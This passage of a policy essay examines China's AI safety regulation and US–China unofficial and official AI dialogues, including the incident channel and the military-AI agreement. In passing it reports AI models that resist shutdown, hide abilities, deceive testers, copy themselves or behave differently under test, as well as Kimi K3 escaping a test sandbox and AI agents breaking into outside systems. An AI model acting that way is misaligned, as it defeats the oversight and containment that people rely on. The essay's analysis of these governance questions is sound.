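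- In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents. The Straits Times reports that developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and that users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. These come closest to a rule on loss of control, though they deal with agents in use and don't make a laboratory prove that a model is safe before release.
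- TC260 has set up a working group on AI safety, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports, which may speed up national standards.

Chinese regulators can act quickly. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a finished regulation on AI companions that requires parental consent for children under 14 and bans virtual partners for minors. The lack of a comparable rule for the most advanced models therefore looks like a choice, or at least a sign that officials haven't decided what they want. A speaker on ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* favoured the second explanation, saying that AI safety had risen much higher on the government's agenda but officials "haven't made up their mind".

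### The case that Chinese leaders are serious

MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) is the fullest collection of encouraging statements. In 2023, China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". In January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned in Davos about reckless competition between countries. Together with Xi's speech and the 2026 Framework, these statements show that the concern has lasted for years and reached the top of the party.

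MIRI, an American research institute, wants international limits on advanced AI, so it naturally picked the promising signals. Several come from scientists who don't speak for the government, and MIRI attributes the Action Plan to the foreign ministry, which only posted it. It is also easy to make statements without acting on them.

Technical work takes more effort than statements, so it is better evidence of shared concern. During WAIC 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing severe risks from general-purpose models. It sets red lines and early warning indicators for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons, deception, self-replication and AI research that runs out of control. The researchers then tested 18 leading models against both. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* calls this a significant step and mentions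 that the laboratory used testing software from Britain's AI Security Institute. The laboratory also co-hosted the scientists' dialogue during the week of WAIC, and its framework matches the Shanghai Consensus much more closely than the Action Plan does.

Paul Triolo saw a further change at WAIC in 2026. In his part of the report by Graylin and colleagues, he describes a network of laboratories, universities and standards bodies that each do part of the safety work, and he thinks outsiders were wrong to keep looking for a single Chinese safety institute. Some companies are also taking safety measures. The autumn 2026 briefs in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* cover a staged release of the model GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance and limits on the hacking abilities of Moonshot's Kimi.

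### The case that safety comes second

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is the obvious place to look for Chinese commitment to AI safety, because it presents itself as the country's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. It is also closely linked to the dialogue, since at least four of the seven CnAISDA leaders named by AI Frontiers (Fu Ying, Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Wei Kai) signed the Shanghai Consensus. An official of China's planning commission confirmed at WAIC 2025 that the government had supported the association's creation.

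Yet in the months after that conference, AI Frontiers found that the body had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese. Party leaders had called in 2024 for an "AI safety supervision system", and many observers expected an institute that would test models, but the result was a platform for talking to foreigners. The article draws on a longer study, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), so the two count as one assessment. The network Triolo describes partly answers this criticism, but he concedes there is little public sign that the Shanghai AI Laboratory can demand access to a company's model before release. The laboratory also builds models itself, so it would be judging its competitors.

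Companies' promises are weak as well. Seventeen Chinese firms signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024, and CnAISDA presented a revised version at WAIC 2025. In the revision, companies promise to prevent risks in undefined "frontier fields", and the earlier references to agents and robots are gone. Concordia AI found the published examples of company practice too generic to reveal much about any one firm. It counts five new signatories in addition to the original 17, while AI Frontiers reports that DeepSeek was missing from the second round. AI Frontiers adds that none of the Chinese companies that signed the 2024 international commitments in Seoul had fulfilled them, though compliance was patchy everywhere.

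The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to DeepSeek, the American company xAI and the French company Mistral, so poor safety practice is not limited to Chinese companies.

Official texts are fairly open about priorities. TC260 gives development and safety equal weight in one clause and calls innovation the "first priority" in the next. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low governance priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. Graylin's contacts close to the regulators told him that safety in practice means security and control of information.

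Diplomatic concerns can also take priority over safety. *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (Lim, 2026) describes how the foreign ministry rebuked Dario Amodei of Anthropic on 14 September 2026 over an essay on AI's dangers that cast the race as one between democracies and authoritarian states. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that the ministry dismissed the idea of slowing down as "fearmongering". TC260 published its warning about self-improving AI on the same day as the rebuke. Lim's explanation is that China wants an equal say when countries set the standards. *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks* (Hürriyet Daily News) quotes a harsher view from Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, that China's willingness to make and keep robust international safety commitments "is low".

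The sceptics are right that Chinese developers don't have to do much at present. They are less convincing when they treat the official language as empty, because a government that only wanted to impress foreigners would have little reason to include shutdown resistance and hidden abilities in technical guidance for its own companies.

### What "controllable" means

Chinese officials have wanted AI to be "safe, secure and controllable" for years, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs uses the phrase in its account of Xi's speech. The Shanghai scientists could easily endorse it. But Arcesati points out in the DigiChina forum that "controllable" (*kekong*) may refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Xi also used a different term, "loss of control" (*shikong*), and she thinks he probably meant AI systems that go wrong, but she is not persuaded that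 Chinese leaders worry about alignment as safety researchers understand it. An essay in the party's main theory journal, published the day before the speech, suggested a broader idea of human control that includes preserving people's judgement and power in an age of AI.

Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group reads the same speech more hopefully. She notes that Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of their remarks, while Xi gave prominence to "inherent" risks and early warning. She thinks the danger no longer seems distant because Chinese models have nearly caught up, and that a country that wants to lead has to address what worries everyone else. She leaves open whether the shift is opportunistic. Schaefer puts more weight on Xi's concern for stability. She expects more testing before release and stricter limits on what companies may publish, both of which could happen whether or not Xi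 cares about alignment.

Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) gives the bluntest political reading, in which human control effectively means control by party bodies such as the CAC. That reading is plausible and compatible with the scientists' meaning. A party that wants to control AI needs systems that follow instructions, so a model that doesn't shut down on command is as much a problem for the CAC as for scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton.

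The TC260 framework uses "safety" in all of these senses. It warns that poorly aligned models may not absorb safety rules and that people may be unable to interrupt them. It also warns that bad training data can distort a model's values and lead it to produce illegal content, and it lists foreign export controls that cut off chips and software as a safety risk. These meanings can conflict, so it matters which one takes priority. A model that follows its user's instructions may break the censorship rules, and a laboratory restricted to scarce domestic chips may do less testing.

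The clearest test of what Chinese policy means by "controllable" would be a model made in China, on Chinese chips, that never produces forbidden content but resists shutdown or deceives its testers. If the word mainly means political control or technological independence, regulators would allow the model's release. If it includes alignment, they would block it, even if that hurt the company and China's position in the AI race. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was a partial case in August 2026, when it got around a testing sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute. A public account of what Chinese regulators did about that would be better evidence of their priorities than another speech.

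An AI law would also help show how far Chinese policy shares the scientists' concerns. A Chinese diplomat told a UN meeting in August that research into broader legislation was speeding up, and several groups of scholars have written drafts. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* proposes a reasonable standard: whether China adopts binding rules at least as strong as SB 53, the California law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. What any mandatory tests measure would matter just as much. Tests are often optional at present. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes a state-affiliated institute inviting companies to register for its assessments, which a company that expects to fail can skip.

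## Whether unofficial US–China talks achieve anything

Unofficial talks between Chinese and American experts continued while the two governments went more than two years without formally discussing AI risks. Some of the experts' ideas resemble what the governments later agreed to, but there is little public evidence that the talks caused those agreements. Alarm about the hacking abilities of new models better explains the return of official talks in 2026.

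The Shanghai meeting is one of many track-two, or unofficial, dialogues on AI safety between China and the West. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who now works on AI safety, cites a count of 12.

### What the talks are good for

One of the longest-running unofficial dialogues is on AI and national security, held since 2019 by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University. Two of its American participants, the former government officials R. David Edelman and Ryan Hass, defend it in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). Edelman mainly argues that governments have "total deniability" about whatever comes out of such talks. If a minister floats an idea, the other side can treat it as an offer or leak it, but if a professor does, both governments can see how it is received and then ignore it.

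Edelman also thinks outsiders can do work that officials have no time for, such as a hundred hours of discussion or a 50-page study of one question. He says a track-two dialogue can never have more access than official talks, so it has to contribute better ideas.

Experts can also clarify what each side means by its terms. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), Edelman's Chinese counterpart in the dialogue, hosted a discussion of shared terminology in CISS's *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026). Officials who mean different things by "safety" can easily prepare to discuss different issues at the same meeting.

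Lastly, unofficial talks can keep the two sides in contact when official channels close. The governments held no AI talks between May 2024 and the late summer of 2026, but during that time the scientists of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) met in Venice, Shanghai and London. Hass says progress in his own dialogue has been "very jagged", with meetings that seem to achieve nothing and then a sudden improvement. Such uneven progress is a fair reason for patience, but it also makes it hard to tell when a dialogue has failed.

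Bad relations between the US and China also hamper unofficial talks. Xiao writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that researchers from the two countries have fewer and fewer chances to meet. She wants safe venues, online or in third countries, where people can disagree without risking their next visa or their employer's reputation. She points out that experts at IDAIS and elsewhere already discuss many of the technical questions, and concludes that the main obstacles are "less technical than political".

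Xiao is probably right about information-sharing and too optimistic about red lines. The newsletter Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* describes a verification problem that goodwill alone wouldn't solve. To look inside a model, inspectors may need its weights, code and training data, which Chinese experts regard as off limits. If they only test it from outside, they may not be able to tell whether the developer is keeping its promises.

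Edelman, Hass and Xiao all take part in the dialogue they defend, so they know it first-hand but also have an incentive to believe it is worthwhile. Their claims are harder to check because the talks are deniable, and a government that picks up an idea in a private meeting does not have to say so. The lack of public evidence is therefore only weak evidence against the talks, but it means readers must take much of the case for them on trust.

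### The objections

Some critics object to giving Chinese experts any platform. On 29 April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders held a public discussion of AI's "existential threat" with American and Chinese scientists. He had invited Xue Lan, who signed the Shanghai Consensus, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and venture capitalist Marc Andreessen criticised Sanders for including Chinese scientists. Sanders replied that if Trump could sit down with Xi Jinping, scientists could sit down with each other.

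The worry is reasonable. According to Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China*, Xue told the panel that the story of a US–China AI race was "inaccurate" and asked for "safe zones" where the countries could cooperate. He advises China's cabinet, and Americans who stop believing in the race have less reason to support chip export controls. Kimmel adds that a government may want talks mainly to look like a responsible power or to delay binding rules.

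But the objection applies much better to a public event in Washington than to a closed meeting, where there is no audience to win over. Bessent's own record also weakens it, since he evidently did not object to discussing AI with China as such. Five days before the event, a Treasury official had announced that AI would be on the agenda for Trump's meeting with Xi, and Bessent went on to lead the American side of the talks.

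Jeannette Chu, once the senior export control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing, gives a more hard-headed reply. In Chow (2026), *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, she says that talking is how the United States sees where Chinese AI is going, and asks whether Americans want to cut themselves off from learning about China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. Although she was defending official talks, her argument also applies to unofficial ones. It may persuade hawks in Washington, but it also confirms some Chinese experts' suspicion that joint testing would be a way to gather intelligence on their companies.

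Another objection is that the two sides mean different things by AI safety. The writer of Geopolitechs, who has joined several track-two meetings, found that Chinese policymakers and company staff were mostly thinking of existing problems, such as American chip restrictions, content rules and copyright. The Americans wanted to discuss catastrophic risks and loss of control over future agents. Some Chinese participants asked why a country without a federal AI law should lead the conversation. Kimmel warns that an agreement on terms the countries define differently "carries little weight".

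This is a strong reason not to sign something quickly, but only a weak objection to talking, since people have to talk to discover the difference. The IDAIS scientists partly avoided the problem by naming specific behaviours, such as a model copying itself or deceiving its creators. It is easier to agree on whether a model has copied itself than on whether it is "controllable". However, scientists who already worry about loss of control can agree on such a list much faster than two governments can.

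The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, accepts talks but opposes any formal agreement. Its paper *AI Dialogue with China* bases this position on two precedents. Japan left the Washington naval treaties in 1934 and built ships without restriction, after the other signatories had spent years planning their fleets around the limits. The Soviet Union secretly built a huge biological weapons programme despite signing the Biological Weapons Convention. R Street thinks cheating on an AI treaty would be easier still, because inspectors cannot measure a model the way they can weigh a battleship, and research that breaks the rules looks just like research that follows them.

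This counts against the Shanghai signatories' demand for red lines that outsiders can verify, but not against track-two dialogue, and R Street wants the governments to keep talking. The best reply is that verification may improve, which is why the scientists in Venice asked for research into it. Until it does, R Street's objection is sound. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, reached a similar view at a Brookings event that October, covered in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Asked whether arms control was the right framework, he answered, "The short answer is no," and he thought standards and guidelines were more realistic.

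Finally, talks about safety can give away capabilities. Experts who explain how they test whether a model could help to make a biological weapon may also reveal what information such a model would need. Scott Singer, who convenes track-two dialogues, proposes limits in Singer (2026), *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*. Each side could describe how it organises red teams, but should not reveal the prompts it uses to extract sensitive data or the specialist biology it feeds into a model. He also wants the American government to consult developers, who know best what is sensitive.

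Singer's limits are meant for official delegations, which can clear their material in advance. A scientist at a private meeting may have to decide on the spot what to share, so the risk is probably harder to manage there. Some subjects are safer than others. At the Brookings event, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested comparing ways to build sandboxes (closed test environments) that a model can't escape, and ways to test models that behave differently when they recognise a test. Most of that knowledge helps developers contain a model and does little to make it more powerful.

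### Kimmel's poll

In September 2026, Kimmel tried to find out which subjects the two governments might still be able to discuss productively despite the politics. He asked 13 people to rate 12 possible topics for official talks from 1 to 5 on feasibility (the chance of meaningful progress) and, separately, on value in reducing serious risks from advanced AI. Seven were former American officials who had taken part in official dialogues with China under Obama, Trump or Biden. The other six came from track-two and AI safety work.

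Both groups thought cooperation was valuable, but they disagreed about what was possible. The former officials put only two topics above 50 percent for feasibility: nuclear risk, on which the governments had already made a statement, and using new models to close security holes in open-source software. The track-two group was more optimistic about nearly every topic and considered the topics more urgent.

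Four topics did best when Kimmel combined the two scores:

- the danger that current or near-future models help someone make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- biosecurity controls on models
- risks from non-state actors
- nuclear risk

Kimmel found the former officials through his own professional contacts and the others through contacts and referrals, so neither group is a representative sample. In a group of seven, one person changing a score from 3 to 4 raises the average by a seventh of a point, which could be enough to move a topic above the midpoint. The officials were all American, so the poll doesn't include the views of their Chinese counterparts. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) supplied some of the topics. Its first author works for the Safe AI Forum, which organises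 IDAIS, so people close to the dialogues helped to set the questions.

For these reasons, the ranking of individual topics deserves little weight. The gap between the groups is more interesting because it runs in the same direction on almost every topic. People who choose to join track-two talks are likely to be hopeful about them, while the officials have seen official channels fail. China suspended several dialogues after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022, and during the 2023 spy balloon incident its military did not connect a call from the American defence secretary on a crisis line. An idea that sounds workable in a private seminar may look much worse to officials with that experience.

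### From Geneva to the nuclear statement

The first official US–China talks on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024. Experts had already done some of the groundwork. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue was about five years old, IDAIS had met twice, and Henry Kissinger had discussed cooperation on AI risks with Xi in 2023. None of this shows that experts' efforts led to the meeting, and if they were supposed to prepare the governments for it, they failed.

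Singer writes that the Americans brought technical experts to the governments' meeting to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy specialists who wanted Washington to lift export controls. Hass calls the meeting "shambolic" and blames poor diplomatic preparation. He may be right, but his own unofficial dialogue was meant partly to help each side understand the other, so either its participants had not noticed how far apart the governments were, or the governments did not listen to them.

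Siddiqui and colleagues compared 44 policy and company documents from the US and China, collected in April 2024, a month before the Geneva talks. They found at least moderate agreement on every major category of risk except privacy. Governments can evidently write similar things about AI and still have unproductive talks.

In November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans must keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The case for unofficial influence is strongest here, because the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had spent years on AI and national security. But in their podcast Edelman and Hass don't claim credit for the statement, and Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* traces it to the official talks in Geneva. The promise also required little of the United States, which had adopted the same policy for its own arsenal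 in 2022. Track-two experts may well have helped with the idea, but neither government wanted to give AI control of nuclear weapons, so they didn't need much help to agree.

### Why the governments started talking again

Official talks then stopped until Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, when he and Xi agreed to start a new AI dialogue. Concordia AI lists several Chinese experts who had called for something like it. Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences asked at Davos in January for official talks to resume, and the former vice minister Fu Ying, who signed the Shanghai Consensus, urged cooperation on catastrophic risks at Munich in February.

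The timing suggests another cause. In April Anthropic released Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities, to a small group of trusted users. By 24 April the Treasury was talking about AI safety and non-state actors as subjects for the summit. Bessent had warned that AI could be used to attack American banks, and he said the new talks were meant to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors.

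Geopolitechs explains why this would lead Washington to approach Beijing in particular. Estimates at the time put Chinese models well under a year behind American ones. If the United States restricted models like Mythos and China did not, criminals could get the same abilities from a Chinese model. If American developers had to wait for safety reviews, their Chinese competitors would catch up. Washington thus had strong reasons to want China involved, regardless of what the experts had been discussing. The newsletter's writer enjoys track-two talks and thinks highly of the people in them, but still treats Mythos as the likely trigger.

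The best remaining argument for the experts is that a shock creates demand for ideas that someone must already have prepared. This is plausible, and the next agreement will be a fair test of it.

### The incident channel

Bessent expected the new talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to start. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the first exchange took place in September as part of trade consultations. According to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026), Bessent used his meeting with Vice Premier He Lifeng to propose that the countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

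Days later, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the governments agreed on a regular AI dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists these together as one of eight items. The White House announced that the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but the Chinese list still uses "AI".

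This agreement is the closest match to what track-two experts had proposed. On 3 September, Xiao had recommended setting up ways to communicate about serious AI incidents, starting with emergency contact points in the relevant agencies. She and Cai Cuihong of Fudan University had made similar suggestions in May. But a hotline is the first thing many people think of when two rivals fear an accident. R Street, which does not favor AI treaties, had also recommended crisis channels in May. Several AI agents had broken into outside systems over the summer, which gave officials a new reason to want a hotline. The experts may have influenced Bessent's proposal, but too many others were suggesting similar ideas to give the experts the credit.

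The channel is still mostly a promise. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would have to report. Even an established line may go unused, as the unanswered call during the balloon incident showed. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). For now, this American position rules out the international body that the Shanghai signatories want.

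### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. According to Bessent, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the leaders agreed that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". As described, this agreement goes well beyond the nuclear statement because it also covers conventional war. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

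Sun Chenghao, a colleague of Xiao's at Tsinghua, had published a plan in May for building on the 2024 statement. He wanted to bring in other nuclear powers and add detailed methods for assessing and controlling the risks. Judging by Bessent's account, the leaders agreed to neither in Shenzhen. They applied the 2024 principle more broadly, which officials could do without outside help. Experts would have had most to offer on the detailed methods.

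The two presidents were also still far apart on any wider agreement, as Euronews reported in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). They were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### The London statement and the official agenda

The Safe AI Forum organised the London meeting with Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative, and the IDAIS scientists there focused on cyberattacks and biological misuse. Tsinghua University reports that they wanted governments to coordinate prevention, protect critical infrastructure, strengthen the safeguards on advanced models and get better at evaluating them.

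This is very close to the official agenda. Bessent and the London signatories were both worried about what non-state actors could do with powerful models, and the topics that scored best in Kimmel's poll reflected similar concerns. But the London statement is unlikely to have set the agenda, because Tsinghua published its report on 3 June, almost six weeks after the Treasury had named non-state actors as a subject for the summit. More probably, scientists and officials were reacting to the same models, or the scientists chose subjects that governments were ready to hear about.

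If they did choose that way, it was sensible, but it meant that loss of control, the main subject in Shanghai, got much less attention in London. The subject has a small place in the official talks. Before the May summit the Wall Street Journal reported that the governments might discuss models that behave unexpectedly, and Xiao later put unexpected behaviour by advanced models on her list of incidents that a channel should cover. The governments haven't published a definition of an incident. Writing one is the kind of slow, detailed work that Edelman says officials have no time for, and experts from both countries could draft it without seeing anyone's model weights. If the governments adopted a definition from one of these dialogues, and it counted a model resisting its operators as an incident, defenders of track-two talks would have the evidence they now lack.
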